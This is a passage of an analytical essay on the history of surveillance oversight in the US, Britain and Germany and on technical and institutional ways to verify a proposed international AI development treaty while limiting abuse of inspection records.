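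Without a quorum, the board could not vote to open a new investigation or adopt a report like the one on phone records. It did release a review in September 2025 that found the agencies had updated their privacy rules as a 2022 presidential order required, but the review mainly covered written procedures and training. The board had become much weaker without being abolished or having its legal powers changed.

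Trump also dismissed about seventeen inspectors general in the same month. The Justice Department's inspector general was not among them. According to California Insider, his office reported in 2025 that the FBI was following the search rules better, but that oversight from inside and outside the bureau was still "critical".

### Which checks worked

| Abuse | How long it had lasted | Who exposed it |
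|---|---|---|
| CIA letter-opening | 20 years | Official investigators, after press reports |
| NSA telegram collection | Nearly 30 years | Congressional investigators |
| COINTELPRO | 15 years | Burglars |
| Warrantless wiretapping after 2001 | 4 years | Journalists with secret sources |
| Bulk phone records | Nearly 12 years | Edward Snowden |
| Breaking the court's rules on phone records | Nearly 3 years | Justice Department lawyers |
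| False statements about Carter Page | About a year | An inspector general, two years later |
| FBI searches for people in homicide reports | More than 3 years | Justice Department reviewers |
| Unlogged filter searches | Unknown | The surveillance court, then journalists |

Auditors and judges were fairly good at finding officials who broke a rule, but much worse at stopping programmes that senior officials had approved. No auditor would have reported the bulk collection of phone records as a violation, because a court had authorised it. Outsiders had to learn about the programme before anyone could argue publicly that it was illegal and nearly useless. A treaty body could likewise have excellent internal auditors and still be oppressive, if the rule it followed was itself oppressive.

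Most of the formal checks depend at some point on the executive's goodwill. The court needs honest applications, auditors need complete logs, the board needs members whom the president has not dismissed, and the public can read a ruling only after officials release it. These checks worked best when officials had something to lose, such as access to the database or the renewal of a law, and worst when the government could keep the evidence secret. Nobody has yet lost a job or a power over the 2026 ruling, which remains unpublished.

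Leaks did not depend on goodwill, but they are a poor substitute for oversight because they come late and by chance, and can expose legitimate secrets along with abuses. Leakers also put themselves at great risk. The United States charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since 2013. The MIRI draft would protect people who report forbidden AI work, but apparently not an inspector who reported that colleagues were using the treaty to spy on a government's critics.

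The exposures led to reform because newspapers could publish, courts outside the secret system could rule, and voters could replace the people in charge. All three were independent of the surveillance system, and American officials could not shut them down. An international inspectorate would have no electorate, and some of its member states have no free press. If it copied the American court, board and auditors, it would adopt the parts of the system that most often needed outside help.

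## Surveillance oversight and temporary powers in other countries

Some of the failures of American oversight might be specific to American law, which gives foreigners abroad little protection and has let a president empty an oversight board. Britain and Germany have each tried to do better. Britain requires a judge to approve each of the most intrusive warrants, and Germany's highest court has ruled that German intelligence agencies must respect the rights of foreigners abroad.

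### Britain's double lock

Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency that wants to read somebody's messages needs a warrant from a minister, and a senior judge must then approve the minister's decision. (For police hacking, a chief officer issues the warrant instead.) The judges belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which also inspects about 600 public authorities.

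According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), its judges considered about 6,500 warrants for interception, hacking and bulk data in 2024 and refused ten, or roughly one in 650, compared with about one in 3,000 at the American surveillance court. Both rates understate what the judges do. In 93 cases the British judges asked for more information, and most of those applications were approved after an explanation or a change.

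The double lock covers only a small part of British surveillance. In 2024 the authorities issued 363,656 warrants and authorisations, and 345,567 of them were for communications data, which show who contacted whom, when and from where. Officials approve nearly all communications data authorisations without a judge.

IPCO also counts mistakes:

| Errors reported | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MI5 (domestic intelligence) | 143 | 203 |
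| GCHQ (communications intelligence) | 59 | 116 |
| SIS (foreign intelligence) | 20 | 14 |
| National Crime Agency, interception | 18 | 47 |
| Communications data, police and other bodies | 1,551 | 1,730 |
| Errors judged serious | 2 | 0 |

The 1,730 communications data errors, about a fifth of them made by phone and internet companies, amount to 0.5 percent of authorisations. Much of the rise in errors found at MI5 came from stricter checks on why staff had looked at bulk personal datasets, which hold information on large numbers of people. Most of the new errors were typing mistakes. The National Crime Agency's figures are more worrying, because IPCO saw no sign by the end of the year that the agency's errors were becoming less frequent.

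The count of zero serious errors depends on a strict definition, under which an error is serious only if it caused a person significant harm and telling them is in the public interest. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* lists two serious errors in 2023, one involving the seizure of migrants' phones and the other a wrongful arrest. In 2024 the office investigated nine possible cases, in which police trying to help someone in danger had gone to the wrong address, and decided that none had caused enough harm to count as serious. McNamara (2019), in *Serious mistakes in exercising investigatory powers*, asked for more clarity about how often the people affected find out. People who never learn of a mistake cannot take it to the tribunal that hears complaints.

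As in the United States, overseers rely on the agencies to be honest. The authorities themselves report most of the errors that IPCO counts. A BBC journalist's record of his phone calls with MI5, rather than an inspection, exposed false evidence MI5 had given to courts about an informant known as Agent X.

Ministers can also weaken the office without changing its legal powers. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to let the commissioner see certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority, and did not release them until September 2024. The Home Secretary, who signs many of the warrants, also sets IPCO's budget and cut it by about 4 percent for 2025–26, to £15.31 million. IPCO warned that more cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. These problems are milder than an American board without a quorum, but a treaty's overseers would be in a similar position if the governments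 they checked funded them.

### What the European court required

Snowden's documents revealed that GCHQ was copying huge amounts of internet traffic from undersea cables. Campaigners and journalists took Britain to the European Court of Human Rights in 2013, and the court's highest panel, the Grand Chamber, ruled in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* on 25 May 2021. As Milford (2021) explains, the judges left governments wide freedom to choose bulk interception but much less freedom over its safeguards, which the court would test against eight criteria. These include the grounds for interception, the way analysts select and use material, limits on storage and sharing, and independent supervision during and after the operation.

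The European Court of Human Rights wanted "end-to-end safeguards" because intrusion grows at each step. A computer copies millions of messages, filters them with search terms called selectors, and passes some to an analyst, who may store or share them. The old British system failed at several points, according to the headnote of *Case of Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. Nobody independent of the government authorised the interception, applications did not list the categories of selectors, and selectors linked to a particular person needed no prior approval within the agency.

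The judges found unanimously that Britain's bulk interception system violated the right to privacy, and they also found that it violated journalists' right to protect their sources (Voorhoof 2021, *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*). But by 12 votes to 5, they accepted Britain's rules for requesting intercepted material from foreign agencies (*UK violated human rights by bulk intercepting regime*).

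The ruling came almost eight years after the first application, and Britain had replaced the law by then. The ruling still set a standard for 47 countries, and no British minister could overrule it. Two years later the same court accepted complaints against Britain from an American and an Italian who lived outside the country, because GCHQ would have intercepted and searched their messages on British territory. An international court can therefore protect people from a government they have no part in choosing if that government has agreed to be bound, but China and the United States do not belong to any such court.

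### Foreigners' rights in Germany

A 2016 law let Germany's foreign intelligence agency, the Federal Intelligence Service (BND), search communications between foreigners abroad without suspecting any of them of anything. Most of the law's challengers were journalists reporting on human rights abuses in conflict zones and authoritarian states. The government replied that the German constitution did not bind the BND when it spied on foreigners abroad, according to Verfassungsblog (2020).

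The constitutional court rejected this on 19 May 2020. The Federal Constitutional Court's *In their current form, the Federal Intelligence Service’s powers to conduct surveillance* (2020) sets out its reasoning:

1. The constitution binds German state authority, and nothing in it limits this to German soil.
2. Privacy of communications and freedom of the press are human rights, so they protect foreigners too.
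3. Foreign intelligence work is important enough to justify some surveillance without suspicion, but only for defined purposes and within limits.
4. The BND need not tell people abroad that it watched them, so they can hardly ever go to court.
5. Independent oversight must therefore make up for the protection they lack.

The court wanted two kinds of oversight. One body, working like a court, would make binding decisions on the main steps, some of them in advance. Another would check any part of the process at random, on its own initiative. The overseers needed their own budget and control of their own staff. The BND could not keep files from them by citing the "third party rule", under which an agency does not pass on a partner's information without permission. Before sharing data with another country, the BND had to make sure the recipient would respect human rights and the rule of law.

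This German precedent is the most useful in Europe for a body that would monitor people who cannot vote for it. Under the MIRI draft, for example, American and Chinese officials could interview an Indian computer scientist who could not vote them out. Under the German principle, her rights would depend on who was exercising power over her, not on her nationality. The court also anticipated that governments might get around those rights by cooperating with each other, which is a danger when several states share inspectors and files.

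The principle has limits, though. The Indian scientist would still depend on overseers she had never met or chosen. The German court also had a constitution to apply and a government that obeyed it. The court let the unlawful powers continue until the end of 2021 because they mattered to foreign policy.

Parliament responded to the court's ruling in favor of privacy by strengthening oversight through an Independent Control Council. Krempl's *BND-Massenüberwachung* described the plan in January 2021 as an authority with 62 staff that would make court-like decisions. The same bill also widened the BND's powers, letting it hack foreign communications companies and search up to 30 percent of the world's networks.

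The think tank interface complained in *Warum der Unabhängige Kontrollrat einer Reform bedarf* that the council checked only the BND's technical surveillance. The BND also used the council as a reason to shut out another overseer, the data protection commissioner, who was supposed to check how the agency handled personal data. When her predecessor asked to see surveillance orders, the BND refused and said that only the council could review them. In March 2026 the Federal Administrative Court held that she could not sue for access, according to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner cannot sue for access to BND information*.

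Germany's parliament passed a large intelligence reform on 13 November 2026 (Hausding, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*, 2026). Four bodies had shared the oversight until then. The plan was to gather their work in the council (Henrich, *Reform der Geheimdienste*). The data protection commissioner lost her role in checking the BND. She had called it "complete nonsense" to expand the agencies' powers while removing them from her control (heise online, *BfDI*). The interior minister replied that Germany had never had stronger controls (Deutschlandfunk, *Bundestag billigt Reform der Geheimdienste*, 2026).

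A single council may close the gap that the BND exploited, but if its members become too friendly with the agency, fewer outsiders will be able to tell. The reform also expands what the council has to oversee. The government's bill allowed the BND to sabotage attackers' computers and to store unexamined metadata for up to twelve months, according to the Bundestag (2026). In 2020 the constitutional court set a six-month limit on storing traffic data in bulk. Deutschlandfunk's *Bundeskabinett beschließt Geheimdienstreform* (2026) reported that the chairman of parliament's oversight panel expects the reform to survive a challenge, while the leader of the liberal FDP expects the court to intervene.

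### Pandemic data and the police

Few governments had collected data on the movements of whole populations before 2020, and many promised to use the data only against Covid-19. Singapore's TraceTogether, an app and token that recorded who had been near whom, was one of the most widely used systems, with more than four million users. Ministers had said its data were only for contact tracing, but in January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could demand the data for criminal investigations and had already done so once, in a murder case.

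Singapore's criminal procedure law already let police demand almost any data, including data from the country's COVID-19 contact-tracing app. The minister in charge of the app admitted that he had not thought of that law when he promised that the data would be used only for contact tracing. After a public outcry, parliament limited police use of the data to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime. Registers of AI researchers or chip owners would carry the same risk, because a treaty might restrict its own inspectors while a member country's police used an ordinary law to demand a copy.

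In China, health codes on people's phones determined whether they could enter buildings or take a train. In June 2022, after several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings, depositors travelled to the city of Zhengzhou to protest. Many found that their codes had turned red, although they were not infected and had not been near anyone who was. An official inquiry found that local officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, only 446 of whom had come to the city. Five officials were punished, but no independent court or regulator was involved. When depositors gathered again in July, men in plain clothes beat them.

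Such abuse also happens in democracies. In Germany, police in Mainz investigating a man's fatal fall in November 2021 obtained the details of 21 possible witnesses from Luca, an app that restaurants used to register guests. The law prohibited this, and prosecutors apologised after journalists reported it. The case was smaller in scale than the one in Zhengzhou, and the police were looking for witnesses to a death, whereas the Zhengzhou officials were trying to prevent a protest.

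Norway's first tracing app, Smittestopp, stored people's locations centrally. In June 2020 the data protection authority warned that it would ban this as out of proportion to the benefit. The public health institute then stopped collecting data and deleted what it had, months before the programme was due to end. Singapore also deleted its TraceTogether data after closing the system in 2023, except for records from the murder case. Both governments largely kept their promises, but neither had much use for the data by then. A list of people who know how to build dangerous AI would stay useful for as long as the ban lasted, so officials would have a much stronger reason to keep it.

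### Whether emergency powers end

Temporary powers sometimes end on time. Most of the temporary provisions in Britain's Coronavirus Act lapsed in March 2022 under its two-year limit. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it six times, and ended it two years later. By then, a new law had copied some of the emergency powers into ordinary law, including house searches and restrictions on where suspects could go. These powers were also supposed to be temporary, but parliament made them permanent in 2021. A sunset clause on an AI treaty could fail in the same way if members copied the treaty's powers into their own laws before those powers expired.

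Individual cases cannot show which outcome is typical. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Lührmann was then at V-Dem, a research project in Sweden that asks thousands of experts to rate how democratic each country is. The finding doesn't prove that emergencies cause the erosion. A leader who already wants more power has a reason to declare an emergency, and a war or an economic collapse could lead to both an emergency and democratic erosion.

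The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt reduced this problem in *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022) by looking at natural disasters, whose timing no government chooses. Disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency power, and human rights suffered more afterwards in countries where it was easier to declare an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected the higher death tolls, and think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. However, countries with strong emergency clauses may differ from others in ways they could not measure, so the comparison can't establish that the clauses caused these outcomes.

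Amanda Edgell and three colleagues at V-Dem recorded violations of democratic standards in 144 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic, between March and December 2020. These included emergency measures without an end date, abuse by police and limits on parliament or the press. They found no sign that countries with more violations had fewer deaths. In its 2021 democracy report, V-Dem counted major violations in 9 democracies and moderate ones in 23, compared with major or moderate violations in 55 autocracies. Over a third of countries had emergency measures with no time limit, but the immediate effect on the level of democracy was small.

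These studies give some support to both sides of the treaty debate. Most democracies took on extraordinary powers and remained democracies, so an emergency does not inevitably lead to tyranny. But most of those powers were meant to last for months. An AI ban might last for decades, and none of the studies followed a temporary power that remained necessary for that long.

### Surveillance and repression

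Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) explains why better information might make a dictator harsher. A ruler who cannot tell supporters from opponents has to keep everybody reasonably content, for example by paying for schools and hospitals. Once surveillance identifies the opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on the rest. Xu tested this in China, where counties installed a national police surveillance system, the Golden Shield, at different times. He compared changes in counties that had just received it with changes in counties that had not. After the system arrived, counties spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public services.

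Facial recognition appears to help rulers prevent protest as well. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest in China with nearly three million government purchasing contracts. Local police bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area. Places that expect trouble buy more cameras, so simply comparing the number of protests in different places would be misleading. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but not how angry they are. Weather that normally brought people onto the streets led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. Companies that won these contracts later produced more software, including for commercial customers.

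This is better evidence of causation than most studies in the field offer, but it comes from one country with no free elections or independent courts. Police who buy cameras may also hire more officers, so the cameras may account for only part of the effect. The results show that surveillance can strengthen an autocracy, but not whether it can turn a democracy into one, which is what a treaty's critics need to know.

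East Germany shows that surveillance can do lasting damage without modern technology. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) compared neighbouring counties on either side of old district borders, where the Stasi, the secret police, had recruited informers at different rates. People in the more heavily watched counties trusted others less and voted less, many years after the Stasi had gone. The Stasi kept its files on paper and relied mainly on informers, whom the MIRI draft also relies on to detect forbidden research.

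A newer study, *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* by Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter, compares what happened in dozens of countries after they received technology from the Chinese company Huawei between 2000 and 2017. In autocracies, the projects were followed by more digital surveillance, more internet shutdowns and more arrests for what people wrote online. The Carters found no such effect in democracies. This is the most direct evidence that a country's existing institutions predict abuse better than the technology does. It is not conclusive, because governments choose what to buy, and a democracy may misuse surveillance in ways that arrests and shutdowns don't capture, such as the FBI's searches for Americans' names.

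Institutions can also change. In a second paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman found that autocracies and weak democracies were the most likely to buy Chinese facial recognition, especially in years of unrest. Their institutions also tended to deteriorate around the time they bought it. The technology may have caused some of that decline, or governments that were already becoming more repressive may have sought it out. Either way, the state of a country's courts and press when it joins an AI treaty is a poor guide to what its officials could do with the treaty's records twenty years later.

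## Technical ways to verify compliance while revealing less

Researchers are trying to develop privacy-preserving verification so that officials have fewer records to misuse. It would let an inspector confirm one fact about a data centre, such as the size of a training run, and learn very little else. Police and intelligence agencies in many countries have used files for purposes other than the original one, and this kind of verification could reduce the number of such files a treaty requires, although it would do much less to reduce files on people.

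### Proving that a training run stayed under a limit

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP, as the MIRI draft does, and a company wants to show that its new model complied. It could hand inspectors its code, data and logs, but those are its main secrets, and the inspectors might work for a rival government. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose that the hardware should issue "receipts" instead. In simplified form:

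1. A protected processor next to each AI chip counts the chip's operations. It attaches the count to each result, with a digital signature that only that processor can produce.
2. When another chip uses the result, its own processor adds its count and signs a new receipt.
3. At the end of training, the processors add up the counts. If three groups of chips performed 3, 2 and 1 × 10^23 operations, the total is 6 × 10^23.
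4. The processors issue a final receipt confirming only that the model took less than 10^24 FLOP. The inspector checks the signature without seeing the exact total, the model or the data.

A receipt can also contain a hash of the training data, which is a short code calculated from a file. Even a tiny change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. If an auditor later asks to see the data, the company cannot substitute something more innocent.

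A valid receipt for one model doesn't rule out a second, secret one, so the company also has to show what its chips were doing the rest of the time. Researchers call this compute accounting. By the same rough arithmetic as before, a thousand H100s can perform about 10^24 useful operations in a month. If receipts cover 95 percent of that, 5 × 10^22 operations are unexplained, which is much too few for a forbidden run. But in a data centre with 100,000 chips, the same 5 percent is 5 × 10^24, five times the limit. The largest sites would need far more exact accounts, and inspectors would have to add up the gaps from month to month.

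### Six layers of verification

Receipts are only one approach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. The paper draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and RAND, an American research organisation, circulated it before formal peer review. It covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

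| Layer | What it observes | What others might learn | Readiness | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Traces of what each chip has done | Ideally, only the result of an agreed check | Some versions are common, but not secure enough against states | Open designs, and ways to check that a finished chip matches its design |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Potentially the model and data, unless the analysis is confidential | Could fit existing chips, but needs development | Suitable taps, and proof that the traffic matches only the declared work |
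| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals | Little from the sensors, but checking a job by re-running it requires code and data | Could fit existing chips, but needs development | Better predictions of power use, and tests for misleading code or data |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Whatever they report | Ready | Unclear how well they would work against loyal staff |
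| Interviews | What employees say | Their own conduct and that of colleagues | Ready | Unclear how often people could lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Anything that spies, hackers and intercepted messages can reveal | Potentially almost anything | Already in use | Hard for third countries to check the findings |

The chip and sensor layers would reveal the least, but they are also the least ready. Baker and colleagues think violators could probably get around them until there is substantial progress on the open problems, whereas informants and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation. A treaty signed next year would therefore rely heavily on people reporting one another. Better lie detectors might make interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

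Having several layers could still protect liberty as well as catch violators. If each of the six layers had an even chance of detecting a violation and their failures were independent, all six together would miss one violation in 64. Without whistleblowers and interviews, the other four would miss one in 16, which some governments might accept to avoid interrogating scientists. In reality the failures would not be fully independent, since a workforce too frightened to report a violation would probably lie about it in interviews too.

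Baker and colleagues say that verification without adequate restraint could expose secrets, hinder innovation and centralise power. They recommend limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement that the technology allows. The technology can work without either restriction, so the treaty would have to require both.

### Using inspectors when the technology isn't ready

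*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, 2024) covers many of the same methods but emphasizes physical access more. Its main claim is that inspectors can often fill in for technology that isn't ready. For example, inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras to establish where the chips are. A more private method would have each chip exchange messages with servers in known locations. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be, and it might reveal only the chip's general region. But chips would first need better protection against tampering.

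Governments can therefore start sooner if they accept more intrusion. Most treaty proposals seem to make that choice. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven rely on inspectors at data centres and only four on verification mechanisms inside chips.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a method that needs little new technology and no access to anyone's code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers to users' questions, but not the much larger streams of data that chips exchange in a big training run. Inspectors would need to check the cables, but not read users' conversations. However, the limits would also hamper some harmless work, and better methods of distributed training could make them less effective.

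Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic than Baker and colleagues about whistleblowers and interviews, and expect both to be effective for verifying many kinds of claim. They also consider using an AI system as the inspector. It could examine everything, report one conclusion and delete the rest. This would reveal very little, but two rival governments would first have to trust the same AI.

### Guarantees built into the chip

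The receipts come from a broader proposal that Petrie and colleagues wrote for ARIA, a British government research agency. They call it flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each device would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure. If somebody tries to open it, the device erases its secret keys and may also destroy the chip.
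2. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can inspect and encrypt it.
3. The processor produces receipts about what the chip has done.
4. If someone has given it rules to enforce, it checks each job against them and blocks those that break them.
5. It regularly installs updates, perhaps every three months. A device could stop working if its owner refused one.

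The designers would publish the design and software so that every government could check for hidden functions. They would keep the self-destruct mechanism separate from the processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

The owner alone, a national government, or a group of states that had to sign every change could control the rules. Who controls them matters more for liberty than anything in the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues argue that requiring several major states to agree would make it hard for one of them to use the rules for its own political ends. This requirement is a reasonable protection against a single hostile government, but it would not protect against two governments that want the same thing.

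If a device only reports violations, inspectors might learn that a company had exceeded the limit, and governments would then argue about sanctions. A device could instead stop a training run before it passes the limit, whoever the owner is. This would work against terrorists, who don't fear punishment, and against powerful states, which can resist it. But blocking leaves no time for an appeal, and a mistake in the rules would stop lawful work everywhere at once.

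Reporting might be enough to keep a treaty stable. In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, the agreement is stable if a cheater would have at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race, developing AI without coordination carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and winning is no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the present balance of power. At these limits, if losing and catastrophe both count as zero, cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01 times as much as complying, so the two options are roughly equal. For a leader who thought winning was twice as good as the present balance, cheating would be worth 1.35 times as much as complying, and that leader would cheat. The result is encouraging only if the relevant leaders see the stakes in roughly the way the model assumes.

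Petrie and colleagues suggest "binding commitments" as an option between reporting and blocking. An owner would lock a rule into its own chips for a fixed time, on condition that its rivals did the same. Outsiders could not impose the rule, and once it was locked in, nobody could secretly drop it before the time was up.

They also discuss operating licences, which an authority would have to renew for an owner to keep using its chips. They acknowledge that a licence for general use would amount to a remote off-switch. To limit that power, chips without a licence could keep a basic set of permissions, a "bill of rights" that always allowed small groups of chips and approved models to run. This is a good idea in principle, but the permissions would have to be nearly perfect from the start, because officials could not reliably correct a loophole later.

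David Dalrymple, who co-wrote the report, originally imagined a more ambitious scheme in which devices would enforce agreed rules without sending any information back, so no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The rules would also have limited all future rules. The report concludes that this is probably not feasible, at least at first. Early devices would have flaws, so inspectors would have to visit some of them. They would need a register of owners to find them, which is the kind of record the original plan was meant to avoid.

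### Buterin's all-or-nothing switch

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes a much simpler device that doesn't monitor what a chip is doing. He would prefer to start with legal liability for harm. If that weren't enough, he would want a way to cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment.

Each piece of industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it run only if it received three signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Consumer computers would not need the chip. The same signatures would work for every machine in the world, and the hardware could also require proof that the bodies had published them openly. No one could practically keep one machine running without keeping all the others running.

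An official with power over individual licences could switch off an opposition newspaper's computers or threaten a small country's banks. With Buterin's switch, the official could stop the newspaper's machines only by stopping industrial AI hardware worldwide, including his own government's. The switch would also make it harder to exempt armies, which Buterin thinks ordinary safety laws would do by default. This matters to him as much as protecting dissidents, because he regards the military as the most likely source of an AI disaster.

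He also argues that the nuisance of going online every week would discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumer devices. This argument seems weak, since most phones and laptops go online every day. He also suggests random inspections, which would do more to reveal machines without the switch, but a country that made its own chips could still leave the switch out of some.

The switch is also too blunt to enforce most of the treaties under discussion. The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing AI, but Buterin's switch would stop a hospital's software as well as a forbidden training run. Governments would hesitate to use it except in an emergency. Because the hardware needs all three signatures, any one of the signing bodies could stop everything, or threaten to, by refusing to sign. Buterin calls the idea a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer now may run on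 a laptop in five years.

### What exists and what is still a proposal

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty mechanisms on a scale from usable now to speculative. The ones a treaty would need most, such as counting operations on the chip and proving cryptographically how a model was trained, were among the least mature. He cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even if work had begun this year, they would not be widespread until some time between 2032 and 2034. By then, chip-making might no longer be concentrated in so few companies.

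Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power the chips draw. Software has used records like these to identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But the users in that test were cooperative, and a treaty would depend on how well the software works against people trying to disguise their work. Ansari found no systematic test of that.

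Some chips on sale also have trusted execution environments, protected areas that record which software is running and restrict what it can do. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that a user can then get evidence from the chip itself instead of trusting whoever owns the building. Engineers have used this technology to build a prototype in which an evaluator tests a company's model without seeing it, and the company doesn't see the test questions. But current chips may not withstand tampering by a determined government, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists both protection against such tampering and privacy for chip owners as open problems.

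Newer prototypes are modest. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a working system that trains a model for an engineer and produces a signed record of the training. Anyone with the record can check whether the model or data has been altered since. So far the system handles only classification and prediction tasks on tables and images, using models far smaller than frontier models. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes how a company could use existing AI chips together with trusted hardware to produce a certificate that it trained a model with a method that limits what the model can reveal about any one person.

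*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Secure Gateway Device", which is probably the most relevant recent design for a treaty. The device would sit where a data centre's network meets the outside world and calculate hashes of all the traffic. The inspector would receive only these hashes, but could later pick some at random and require the company to enter the matching records into a secure facility, which would check them without showing them to the inspector.

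Random checks can be surprisingly powerful. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records at random gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many millions of records there are. An inspector could therefore leave nearly all of a company's traffic unread.

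Rival governments would also have trouble agreeing on a processor they both trust, since either might have tampered with it in the factory. The gateway avoids this problem with optical splitters, simple components that copy a beam of light. The company gets a copy of everything the device sends to the inspector and can confirm that it consists only of hashes.

Nobody has yet demonstrated the gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second, some 2,500 times slower than a single typical connection at the edge of a data centre. Based on existing equipment, they argue that a hardware version could keep up, and they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. Preventing leaks may be harder than reaching the necessary speed. The design assumes that information has no other way out of the building,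 and the AI model's answers could still carry hidden information because engineers cannot always reproduce them exactly.

The gateway also doesn't cover data centres the inspectors don't know about. A commenter made this objection to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on the forum LessWrong that describes a similar system. The writer agreed, and thought tracking the chips was more a political problem than a technical one.

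### Whoever holds the keys

Building control into every chip would give whoever held the keys a ready-made tool for coercion. Petrie and colleagues admit that those who set the rules could "very cheaply exert great power over the uses of the devices". They reply that devices which only report would give states no coercive power they don't already have, and that governments frightened enough to want such devices would impose some kind of oversight anyway. The second point is fair, but the first is too optimistic. A government could order owners to produce receipts about anything the processor can measure, and reliable, easily obtained information makes coercion easier.

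An update might turn a device that only reports into one that also blocks. Engineers can't forbid updates because they need them to fix security flaws, and Petrie and colleagues doubt that early devices could reliably tell a harmless update from a dangerous one. They think the safest devices would only report, and nobody could force owners to update them. Some owners would then keep using devices with known flaws. For a treaty that already has inspectors, that risk seems better than having a remote switch in every data centre.

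Governments can expel inspectors, as North Korea and Iran have shown, but they could not remove a processor sealed inside every chip they had bought. Controls inside chips would also take away a safeguard. The power to expel inspectors is bad for verification, but it protects a country against an inspectorate that has become an instrument of its enemies. Countries with their own chip factories could gradually replace the chips, so the controls would last longest in countries without such factories.

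### Who writes the rules, and who watches researchers

Even perfect proof that a company had followed a rule would not show that the rule was fair or useful. Baker and colleagues point out that someone still has to work out whether staying under a certain FLOP limit makes a model safe. Someone also has to lower the limit as algorithms improve. The same equipment would work equally well for rules unrelated to safety. Petrie and colleagues think it may be possible to prove that a model's training data excluded certain material, for example by showing that all of it came from approved collections. A government could use such proofs to keep dangerous biology out of AI models, but it could also use them to keep out accounts of massacres it had committed.

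Research is harder to verify in this way. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that anyone training a model on monitored chips could submit all the code to inspectors, who would look for forbidden new methods. Software could review the code so that no foreign official had to read it. Inspectors could also examine the training data, for instance to check whether it contained too much text written by another AI. These checks might catch people who developed an idea in secret and then needed a large data centre to use it.

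But the software would need a list of permitted methods, and whoever kept the list would decide which ideas researchers could test. A method missing from the list might be dangerous or merely new, so a human expert would probably have to look at it and talk to the person who wrote it. Ideas that never reached a monitored chip would leave no receipt, so even if its machines revealed little, a treaty would still depend on interviews, informants and intelligence agencies to find them.

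## Proposals for accountable and federated oversight bodies

Software can check a company's code, but a person has to decide which scientist to interview and what to do if she refuses. The people who make those decisions need oversight, and an oversight body can fail in four ways. A government or company may capture the body to serve its own interests. The body may start using its powers for new purposes. It may leave people it wrongs with no way to get a decision reversed. It may also be unable to act when it should. Fixing one of these problems often makes another worse, so each proposal needs checking against all four.

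### Accountability without a world electorate

In a democracy, voters can eventually remove the people who control the secret services. The political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that citizens could have similar control over an international organisation, which he concluded "is not and probably cannot be a democracy" (Dahl, 1999, *Can international organizations be democratic?*). He argued that citizens find it very hard to control foreign policy even in democratic countries, and that citizens of many countries can hardly expect to do better through a larger system. An AI inspectorate would be especially hard for them to control, because much of its work would be technical and secret.

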